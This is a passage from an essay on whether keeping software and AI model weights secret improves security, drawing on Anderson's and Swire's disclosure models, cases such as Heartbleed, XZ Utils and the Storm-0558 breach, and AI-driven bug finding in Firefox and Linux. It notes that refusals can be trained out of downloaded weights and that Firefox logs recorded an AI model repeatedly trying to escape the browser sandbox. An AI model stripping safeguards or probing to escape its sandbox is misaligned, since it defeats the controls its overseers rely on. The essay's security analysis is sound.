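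A sudden fall in λ would be worse than a low value from the start. Suppose outsiders have tested both closed systems at the slow rate, and attackers then get a tool that reads hidden code as easily as open code. The outsiders' 50,000 hours achieved only as much as 5,000 hours on open code, so the heavily tested system now takes 55,000 hours to attack and the lightly tested one 6,000. Both are less secure than if they had been open all along. A leak of the source code would have the same effect. The companies could use the tool on their own code, but they would have to find and fix the backlog of flaws before attackers got to it.

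### When attackers can learn from each attempt

Anderson treated secrecy as a constant that slows everyone down. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, asked when secrecy keeps working. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships".

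Swire thought each slogan was right in its own setting. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Harvard's Cybersecurity Wiki lists these as the open source, military, information sharing and public domain paradigms.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
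| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army can use its chain of command to tell the right people about a weakness and order them to fix it, so publishing the weakness would mainly help the enemy. The maker of a popular program has no chain of command over its users, and it cannot warn a huge number of strangers without also telling attackers. Information sharing covers cases in between, where defenders need the details but should pass them on in confidence. The exchange of AI incident reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed would be an example.

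In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire used a pit covered with leaves to explain how military and computer security differ. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but it works less well if intruders come often, can see where others fell in and can learn from survivors. Most attacks on computers meet all three conditions. An attacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times, see which attempts succeed and post the method online. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire described the "first-time attack" as his unifying idea, meaning that secrecy works best when each attack is like the first.

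A defender can try to stop attackers from reusing what they have learned by varying the defences. Swire suggested that software companies might ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one would not necessarily work on the others, though he recognised that this could introduce new bugs. Changing passwords and keys works in a similar way.

In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), an exchange on a mailing list for security specialists, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs to. Swire answered that he can't always do so when the program runs on somebody else's system. Aitel's objection holds for downloaded models, but Swire's answer applies to hosted ones, because the developer can limit attempts or change a filter between them. Attackers can still share what works, so a secret filter gives less protection than the difficulty facing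 a single attacker would suggest.

Surveillance stays secret longer. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera may never find out it was there. Swire therefore thought open code could suit firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion detection. By his reasoning, an AI company could publish its rules about who may copy a model's weights but keep secret which behaviour sets off an alarm.

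Defenders can easily misjudge how much attackers are learning. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack reviewed a draft of the model and warned that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will take weeks to work out a problem. Swire agreed that attackers' learning was often hard to estimate. His model sets out what a developer should consider but assigns no numbers, so two people could use it and still disagree about the same disclosure.

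Disclosure can also speed up both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) reports that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. An LSE blog post reports the same finding and adds that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure, and that the total number of attacks was about the same in both cases.

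### Hiding things from competitors

Companies also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with attackers. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire distinguished security motives for disclosure or secrecy from competitive ones. His announcement of the paper, *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons* (2005), described the two as largely independent. A company may hide a design to keep rivals from copying it, even if publishing it would be safe. It may also publish something risky because it wants the product to become a standard. Swire found that open-source and closed-software practice were more alike than most people thought. Open-source security experts sometimes rely on hidden firewalls, and makers of closed software disclose a good deal to large customers.

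His 2001 draft shows how a company's interest in secrecy can differ from everyone else's. Suppose disclosing some detail would cost a software company $100 in weaker security but save each of 100 customers $10 on protecting their own systems. The customers' total savings would be $1,000, ten times the company's cost. In a competitive market, customers could insist on disclosure or go elsewhere. A company with market power can keep the detail hidden, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether its real reason is security or fear of competition.

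Anderson argued, more cynically, that security for a vendor "means growing the market and crushing the competition". He gave the example of mobile phones that refused to charge cheaper copies of the genuine battery.

An AI developer that withholds weights usually has both commercial and security motives, because rivals and attackers would both want the file. The two motives are easier to separate for other information. A detailed account of how the developer trained a model is valuable to competitors but may be of little use to someone trying to break into its servers. A general description of who can copy the weights gives rivals very little. A company that cites security for withholding both has a stronger case for some details of its defences than for its training methods, though the case for hiding a training method improves if the method would help others build a dangerous model.

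Companies can also have competitive reasons to favour openness, as chip makers do, but these are no more reliable a guide to security than competitive reasons for secrecy.

### Fixes that do not reach hostile copies

Anderson assumed that defenders fix a bug as soon as somebody finds it. Swire's open source case assumes that the improved defence spreads to other people. Both assumptions hold reasonably well for published weights when a flaw endangers the user, but they fail when the user wants to keep the flaw.

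Testing done after a model's release does not help stop someone from using a downloaded copy to write malware. In the illustration above, the models with 50,000 and 1,000 hours of in-house testing stay at those figures for a person trying to misuse them, however much testing outsiders do later. Even those figures are too favourable, because outsiders who publish flaws save the attacker from having to find them, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away without finding a bug in the usual sense.

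When a developer corrects a hosted model on its own servers, every user's next request goes to the corrected version, even if the user would have preferred the old one. This is better than an ordinary software patch, which many users install late or never. The advantage comes from controlling the running copy, not from hiding how it works, so it would remain even if AI tools brought λ down to 1. The heavily tested hosted model would then take 100,000 hours to attack, compared with 50,000 for the hostile copy, and each further hour of outside testing would widen the gap, unless a thief copied the weights.

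Needham described a similar problem in software that stops people from copying films and music. Such software has to defend against the computer's owner, whereas computer security usually defends against outsiders. He compared this to stopping truck owners from tampering with emission controls or used-car sellers from winding back the odometer. Security professionals told him that without special hardware, the only choice was to hide something from the owner. Safeguards inside published weights have the same weakness.

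The mathematics also applies less well to weights than to code. Anderson's proof assumes that fixing a bug never introduces another, but retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. A single trick may also get past many refusals at once, as with the banks' processors. Nobody can read weights line by line, so λ would have to measure how much faster people find flaws when they can run and alter the file. It could be high for some flaws and close to 1 for those that anyone can find by chatting with the model.

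Defenders can sometimes fix the target of an attack even when they cannot fix the published model, so the damage from publication is not always irreparable. If a published model is good at finding flaws in web browsers, browser makers can use it to find the same flaws and offer users a patch. In Swire's terms, the release helps both attackers and defenders a lot, and the outcome depends largely on how quickly users install the patch. Amodei's example of a virus and a slow vaccine is closer to Swire's military case. A weak model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download fits the public domain case, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

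## What the record of open and closed software shows

The split programs that Anderson wanted to compare are rare, so researchers have mostly compared rival products that do the same job.

### Comparing rival products

In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared eight open and nine closed packages, including browsers, email programs, web servers, operating systems and databases. He took their published flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database as it stood in January 2009, then searched by hand for patches issued by the end of February. The table gives the median product in each group.

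| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity of a typical flaw, from 0 to 10** | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| **Share of flaws rated highly severe** | 30% | 46% |
| **Share of flaws left unpatched** | 18% | 30% |
| **Range of unpatched shares** | 5% to 26% | 4% to 66% |

Neither difference in severity was statistically significant, though the one in highly severe flaws came close (p = 0.06). Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy mattered more than whether it published its code. He also found that people reported flaws at a steady rate in 12 of the 17 packages. If flaws do not get harder to find, Anderson's model supports secrecy, but the steady rate could also mean that more people were looking.

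The finding of no difference is weaker than it sounds, because a test on 17 products can easily miss a real effect, and the open group did better on all three medians. But six of the nine closed products came from Microsoft, so the study partly compares Microsoft with everyone else. Microsoft had left only 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, and about two-thirds of those in Internet Explorer 7 and Outlook Express 6. Apple had left 7% unpatched and Oracle 13%, lower shares than most of the open projects.

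Schryen's figures also show why a count of known flaws is a poor measure of security. Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. The database listed fewer flaws for Internet Explorer (74) than for Firefox (167), but Microsoft had left 49 unpatched, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had left 34.

Published counts of flaws leave out those that nobody has found or that a vendor has repaired quietly. Large, popular programs also attract more people who look for flaws. Vendors count differently too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company listed 316 flaws found by its own staff under three database entries. Some browser makers give such flaws no entry.

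Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead. He found that attackers were more likely to exploit a known flaw in open-source software than one in closed software, did so sooner, and made more attempts, LinuxInsider reported in 2010. This is compatible with Schryen's results, because two vendors can patch equally well even if readable code makes attacks easier to write. Ransbotham's result counts against openness, but only for flaws that were already known.

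More recently, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, measured how long developers took to fix the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. The Linux average covers only 25 flaws, and a fix in the public code can take months more to reach users' phones. Companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat also pay many Linux developers, so Linux is far from a volunteer project.

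### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called a heartbeat, which checks that a connection still works by having one computer send a short message that the other sends back. The sender also gives the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

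The flaw, later named Heartbleed, stayed in the public code for two years. A Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014. The monitoring company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

OpenSSL's foundation had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some consulting income, and only one person worked on the library full time. Within three weeks, 13 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total, to a new fund for neglected open-source projects. The fund later paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

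The faulty OpenSSL code was public, but hardly anyone had a reason to read it, and the people who found the flaw worked for security teams. A closed library would not necessarily have been safer. In November 2014, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Schannel, its closed counterpart to OpenSSL, that could have let an attacker run code on a Windows server.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and without pay. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators now think were fake, complained about how slowly Collin worked and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an unpaid hobby project. Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released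 a version with a hidden backdoor. On many Linux servers, it would have let whoever held a particular key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the database PostgreSQL, noticed that SSH logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

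People often cite the case as a success for open inspection, and it partly was. Freund could take the software apart without asking permission, and other people worked out much of the mechanism within days. But he began investigating because of a slow login, not because he had been reading the code. Tan had disguised the malicious code as test data and included the script that activated it only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers normally look.

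Attackers have done much the same to closed software. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers put a backdoor into updates of Orion, a network management product from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the backdoor went undetected for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. Outsiders found both backdoors, and they found the one in open software much sooner, but Freund's discovery owed so much to luck that the difference in time proves little.

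Openness gave Tan a way in, because a stranger can earn a maintainer's trust by sending patches. A company would at least interview someone before giving them control of a product. But Tan's accomplices also needed an exhausted maintainer to pressure, and a second, paid maintainer might have made their complaints pointless.

### Microsoft in 2002 and 2023

Microsoft kept the source code of its main products closed while its attention to security rose and then slipped, so its history helps separate the effect of investment on security from the effect of openness.

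After the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's software in 2001, Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. The company put the cost at about $100 million. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped run the programme, later reported 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period after release. The fall is large, though the figures are Microsoft's own and bulletin counts are an imperfect measure of security.

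The spending did less to protect customers who ran older software. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it.

By 2023 Microsoft was earning more than $20 billion a year from security products. In May and June of that year, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which allowed it to forge the tokens that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof of login.

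The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its investigation in 2024. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a mistake in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. A key's main advantage as a secret is that it can be replaced, but Microsoft had also stopped replacing such keys, so one from 2016 still worked seven years later.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, as quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). Microsoft could plainly have afforded better security. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave low priority to security investment and rigorous risk management, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange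 state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. The department had paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed access logs, which many other victims lacked. Customers can therefore help monitor a closed service, but only as far as the supplier lets them see what is happening.

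Whether anyone was paid to find and fix flaws explains more of these cases than whether the code was public. OpenSSL had very little of this paid work before Heartbleed, and XZ had none. Microsoft improved when it paid for a great deal of it and did badly when security became a lower priority. These cases are not a controlled test, because they are famous for a failure or a company's change of course, and unfunded libraries that never had a disaster are left out. Freund also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since Microsoft employed him but did not pay him to check XZ.

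### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

Until recently, a small number of experts did the paid work of looking for software flaws. In 2026 AI systems began to do much of it. Mozilla's engineers had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on Firefox's code, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful. In February 2026 Anthropic sent them a batch of real flaws it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and the engineers then built their own system to look for flaws.

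The system assigns a model to one file, tells it the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Running the test exposes most false alarms. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is, and write, review and release a fix. When Mozilla gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, it could put the model straight into this process.

Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, though an attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

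Some of the Firefox flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found were 15 or 20 years old, in code that anyone could read and that researchers had tested heavily. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Publishing the code had evidently not attracted enough expert time to find these flaws, and the AI system did that work cheaply.

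Earlier investment in security also helped. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code that displays web pages, by tampering with shared objects in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla had locked those objects rather than repair each case separately, and its logs recorded many failed attempts by the AI to escape this way.

OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its attention to security, had a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years until Anthropic found it with Mythos. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine over the network. Schryen had already cited a study in which half of OpenBSD's original flaws survived for at least 2.6 years, and he thought this counted against the idea that enough readers will soon find every bug.

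Attackers can use similar tools. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) thought that such discoveries favour defenders who can patch flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Mozilla can do both because it has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself.

### The dispute about closing source code

On 14 April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would stop publishing the code of its main product. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Bailey Pumfleet compared open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He argued that exploiting an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but an AI system can now scan a whole codebase systematically. Commercial scanners each turned up different flaws, so the company could never be sure it had found them all. He concluded that hiding the code would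 reduce the risk to customers' data, though he admitted this was not a perfect solution. Cal.com left a separate version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists.

The company had reason to worry. In January it had published a fix for a flaw that let an attacker take over any user's account by supplying the user's email address, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, which recorded no known attacks. But It's FOSS pointed out that Cal.com had already rewritten parts of its working system, including the login code, making it considerably different from the public version. Attackers therefore learned less about customers' data from the public code than Pumfleet's comparison suggests, and outsiders who read it to help were also less useful.

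A co-founder of Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, replied that "obscurity is brittle". Discourse (2026) argued that AI systems can find flaws in compiled programs and running services without the source code, and that a web application already sends much of its code to every visitor's browser. Closing the rest, it said, would mainly shut out defenders. It also suggested that companies which close their code often want to escape competitors, critics and impatient investors. Discourse has a commercial interest of its own, since it sells hosting for software it has promised to keep open.

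The two companies disagree about how much an attacker gains from having the code, which Anderson called λ. Pumfleet assumes that AI makes the code much more valuable to an attacker, whereas Discourse assumes that AI makes it easier to attack without the code. Neither company offered a measurement. AI may speed up both kinds of attack and leave λ roughly unchanged, in which case AI is no reason to change policy in either direction.

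Discourse's best evidence supports the value of investment more clearly than the value of openness. It had just fixed 50 security issues in one monthly release, but it found them with its own AI scans, which a closed company could also run. A full scan cost about $2,000 at list price, or about $50 on a subsidised subscription. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans. It can also send a fix to all the forums it hosts within hours. Discourse argued that public code creates useful urgency, because a company that expects attackers to read its code will look for flaws earlier. That is plausible, and it would mean that openness indirectly leads to investment.

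A similar argument arose in the British government. NHS England, which runs England's health service, told its staff to make all source code repositories private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The order followed reports of flaws found in its systems with Mythos, according to Kimmich and John's *Open by Default After AI* (2026). Estimates of how many repositories it closed range from nearly 200 to more than 850. Independent researchers had already saved copies, so hiding the code could do little about flaws already in it.

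On 14 May the government's digital service and its technology department responded with guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which told departments to keep publishing code by default. Officials conceded that source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty", especially where repairs are slow, and that AI may increase the effect. But they considered flaws, and how slowly they are repaired, more important than whether attackers could read the code. Under the guidance, a public system should have a named owner, a way to report flaws and agreed deadlines for patches. A team without these should get the staff it needs or shut the system down. The guidance calls closing code "as a substitute for investment" a warning sign, but allows closure where publication would create a specific and credible route to harm.

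Kimmich and John, who support open source, add that downloadable AI models now match the hacking ability of the best closed ones within four or five months. They conclude that hiding code because of what one restricted model can do makes sense only briefly. Their evidence could equally support NHS England's position. If more attackers will soon have such tools, and seeing the code helps them, an organisation that is slow to repair its software has more reason to hide the code in the meantime.

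### Paying for repairs

Finding flaws has become easier much faster than repairing them has. OpenSSL used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70, according to the project's article in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 reports in the past year, 43 led to a published vulnerability. Someone with the right expertise still had to read and answer the others, and it can take longer to show that a suspected flaw is harmless than to confirm a real one.

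Smaller projects have struggled. The developers of curl, a data transfer tool used by many programs, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because too many people sent in poor or invented ones. They also refused all security reports during July so that curl's maintainers could rest. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google suspended its own rewards for open-source flaws on 1 October. In a Linux Foundation survey described in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), maintainers of large projects named burnout as their greatest concern.

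In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to help maintainers deal with security reports, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. That is more than three times what companies pledged in the weeks after Heartbleed, but it has to be shared among a very large number of projects. Funding is also uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation had $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of projects, had $2.4 million.

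Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft paid for both the search for flaws and the checking of results. An AI system examined six open-source projects, and security specialists checked its findings before any maintainer saw them. According to Centrum.cz, the system flagged 9,791 possible flaws, and the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed repair. They had fixed 55 by 15 November. Without the two companies' staff, the volunteers would have had to find those 99 flaws among the 9,791 themselves.

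## Whether profit leads a company to spend on security

In ordinary software, paying people to find and fix flaws seems to have mattered more to security than whether the code was secret or public. The investment argument holds only if profitable AI companies pay for such work, and their incentive to do so depends on how much a breach would cost them.

### How much security is worth buying

No sum of money makes a breach impossible, so a company has to decide when to stop spending. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a company that cares only about its own costs should stop. They used four quantities:

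- v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company buys no extra security
- z, the amount the company spends
- S(z, v), the chance that remains after the spending
- L, the company's own loss from a breach, scaled down if an attack is less than certain

The company picks z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The benefit of security spending is the expected loss it prevents, which a company can compare with the cost. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

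For two broad families of breach function, they proved that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing, and is often much lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, cites proofs that extend the limit to many other functions and counterexamples where it fails.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should sometimes spend nothing on its most vulnerable information. In one of their examples, a company with $400,000 at stake should spend only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it spending lowers the risk too little to be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, an AI company might sensibly guard against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence agency, if each extra million dollars hardly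 lowered the agency's chances.

### When other people bear most of the loss

This illustration uses one of Gordon and Loeb's functions, S = v/(αz + 1), with made-up numbers. An AI company faces a 20% chance of a breach if it spends nothing extra (v = 0.2), and α is 0.1 per million dollars. The first $10 million halves the chance to 10%, and the next $20 million halves it again to 5%.

Under this function, the best amount to spend is (√(vαL) − 1)/α. If a breach would cost the company $500 million, it spends about $22 million, which leaves a 6.3% chance of a breach. But suppose the total damage would be $5 billion, because criminals would use the stolen model against hospitals and businesses. The other $4.5 billion is an external cost, meaning damage to people other than the company. If the company counted the full $5 billion, it would spend $90 million and leave a 2% chance of a breach.

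| Loss that the company counts | Spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Nothing | 20% |
| $500 million | $22 million | 6.3% |
| $1 billion | $35 million | 4.5% |
| $5 billion | $90 million | 2% |

The company stops spending at $22 million because another million would save it only about $1 million, although the same million would save society as a whole about $10 million. If the company did spend $90 million, its spending and remaining expected loss would total $100 million. It would expect to lose the same amount by doing nothing, so it would have no financial reward for the extra protection.

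Revenue does not appear in the formula. Once the company has $22 million to spare, more profit changes its decision only if it also has more to lose from a breach, as it does when it expects large future profits. A start-up worth $50 million cannot lose more than that, however much harm it causes, and in this illustration it spends nothing. The investment argument is therefore right that a richer company will often protect its models better than a poor one, but the richer company may still spend far less than the danger to other people would justify.

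Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets, so the $5 billion row shows the direction of the effect, not how much to spend. They also held the threat constant, but an attacker may try harder to get a more valuable AI model. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that the original model often recommends too little spending. Against such an attacker, a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss.

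The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), concluded that external costs may lead rational private companies to underinvest in security. *Is There a Market Failure In Cybersecurity?* objects that companies often take such costs into account without government intervention. For example, a bank's contract can require its AI supplier to pay for leaked records, so that the supplier bears the bank's loss. But a hospital attacked by someone using a stolen model probably has no contract with the developer, and may never learn which model the attacker used.

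### What buyers cannot see

A bank willing to pay for better security may not be able to tell which supplier has it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only an average price and owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

Suppose each customer would pay $10 more for a secure AI service, and the security would cost $4 per customer. Customers and supplier could both gain. But if a careless supplier can make the same promises and charge the same price, the careful supplier earns $4 less per customer than the careless one. Breaches eventually expose some careless suppliers, but a company can be lucky for years, or fail to notice that anyone has broken in.

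Certificates and outside audits help if the auditor checks the things that matter. An auditor can more easily check whether two employees must approve a copy of the weights than whether a model will always refuse to help with an attack. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Security practices in AI development* (2025) that developers can test such refusals only imperfectly. They compare this to testing ordinary software, where even a simple program can have too many paths for anyone to test them all. A developer may have spent a great deal on safeguards and still be unable to prove to a customer that they work.

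Publishing the weights removes some of this uncertainty. A customer can test a downloaded model privately, for as long as it likes, and can see how the copy on its own machines is protected. But the customer still cannot be sure that the model has no hidden weakness, and cannot learn from the weights how carefully the developer guarded training against sabotage.

### When security delays a product

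Repairing access controls takes engineers away from building new products, and extra checks can slow the researchers who use the systems. In a race to release the best model, these delays may cost the company more than the security work itself. Suppose each $1 million of security spending in the illustration also causes a delay that loses $1 million in sales. The company would then spend only $12 million, and the chance of a breach would rise from 6.3% to 8.9%.

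If every competitor accepted the same delay, none would lose its place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguished between choosing safety over speed in the company's own work and slowing the whole field. Anthropic said that slowing the field needs coordination between government and industry, and that outsiders should be able to verify the slowdown. A rule for everyone would also suit a company that is ahead, because others would find it harder to catch up.

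Competition can also encourage security. A bank may leave a supplier after a breach, and a careful rival can advertise its security record. This works best when the customer suffers the damage and learns about it. Customers have less reason to leave when other people suffer the damage, and some may prefer a supplier whose safeguards block fewer of their own requests.

### What a closed developer has to lose

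A company that sells access to a model has an unusually strong reason to protect the weights, because they are its main asset. It may have spent years and a great deal of money producing them, and a thief could use them without paying for that work. Investors would probably also punish a serious theft, especially if it made them doubt that the company could keep its lead.

The developer's financial loss from a theft depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sold a cheap copy could take many of the developer's customers. A government that used the model secretly for espionage might take none, yet do more damage to everyone else. The developer therefore has the least financial reason to prevent some of the thefts that could most harm other people.

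Stolen weights also lose value as other developers catch up, and Kimmich and John noted that open-weight models soon match the best closed ones at hacking. Someone who stole a model soon after training would gain an ability that almost nobody else had, but a year later the theft might add little to what the thief could download. Guarding a model most heavily when it is new therefore serves the public's interest as well as the developer's.

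The developer's interest is less closely tied to the public's when it comes to safeguards against misuse. When a customer uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim is often not a customer of the developer, and strict filters can drive away people with legitimate work to do. The developer still risks bad publicity, lawsuits and new regulation, but it has less of its own money at stake than in protecting the weights.

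### Open developers and free riding

If criminals misuse an open-weight model, most of the damage also falls on people other than its developer. The developer might lose some of its reputation, but not the subscription revenue that a closed developer risks. Its strongest financial reason to test the model may be that it sells something else, such as chips or cloud computing, to businesses that need to trust the model.

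Open projects also suffer from free riding, which means benefiting from shared work without paying for it. Suppose ten companies use the same open library, and a $3 million security review would save each of them $1 million. Together they would save $10 million, but none has a reason to pay for the review alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. If the review would save one company $4 million, however, that company should pay the full cost even if the other nine contribute nothing.

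This helps explain why large technology companies have paid to maintain open software they depend on, as they did with the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in grants. OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, has recently worked on Linux itself. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 flaws during a run in mid-October and wrote 948 working attacks that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The AI system also drafted repairs, which security researchers were to review before sending reports to Linux's maintainers.

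OpenAI put the cost at about $1.2 million in API credits, or nearly $1,300 for each attack. Those figures presumably use OpenAI's own API prices, so it may have spent less. The project also advertised a model OpenAI plans to sell. Still, every organisation that runs Linux, including OpenAI's competitors, can use the resulting repairs. Money from closed models can evidently pay for the security of open software when the company has enough to gain.

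Large companies have less reason to fix an open-weight model that they don't use. If a model runs in their own products, they may pay to find its hidden weaknesses, because fixing them protects the company. They may have less reason to pay to make the model better at refusing to write malware, because that mostly protects other people.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

Five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI described security warnings that began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express in November 2026. Staff took their concerns to senior executives and the board, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers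 test new models. Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it was among the most targeted organisations in the world, invested heavily in security and now reviewed its internal tools regularly. The unnamed people may have had grievances, and DePue was making a general claim about the industry. But the warnings continued for years while OpenAI's revenue grew enormously, which suggests that revenue alone does not produce security. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman also admitted in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

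According to one person cited in the same Reuters report, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a company-wide effort involving more than 250 people and over 100 services. Staff were told that the work "takes precedence over everything except critical business operations". They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some may have been newly discovered, but the speed suggests that others had stayed open for lack of attention.

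Anthropic acted earlier, starting in April, although it did not disclose the work until August (Fortune, 2026). It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers as well, and paused most new product features. The company said that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, and that Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The transfers were temporary, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

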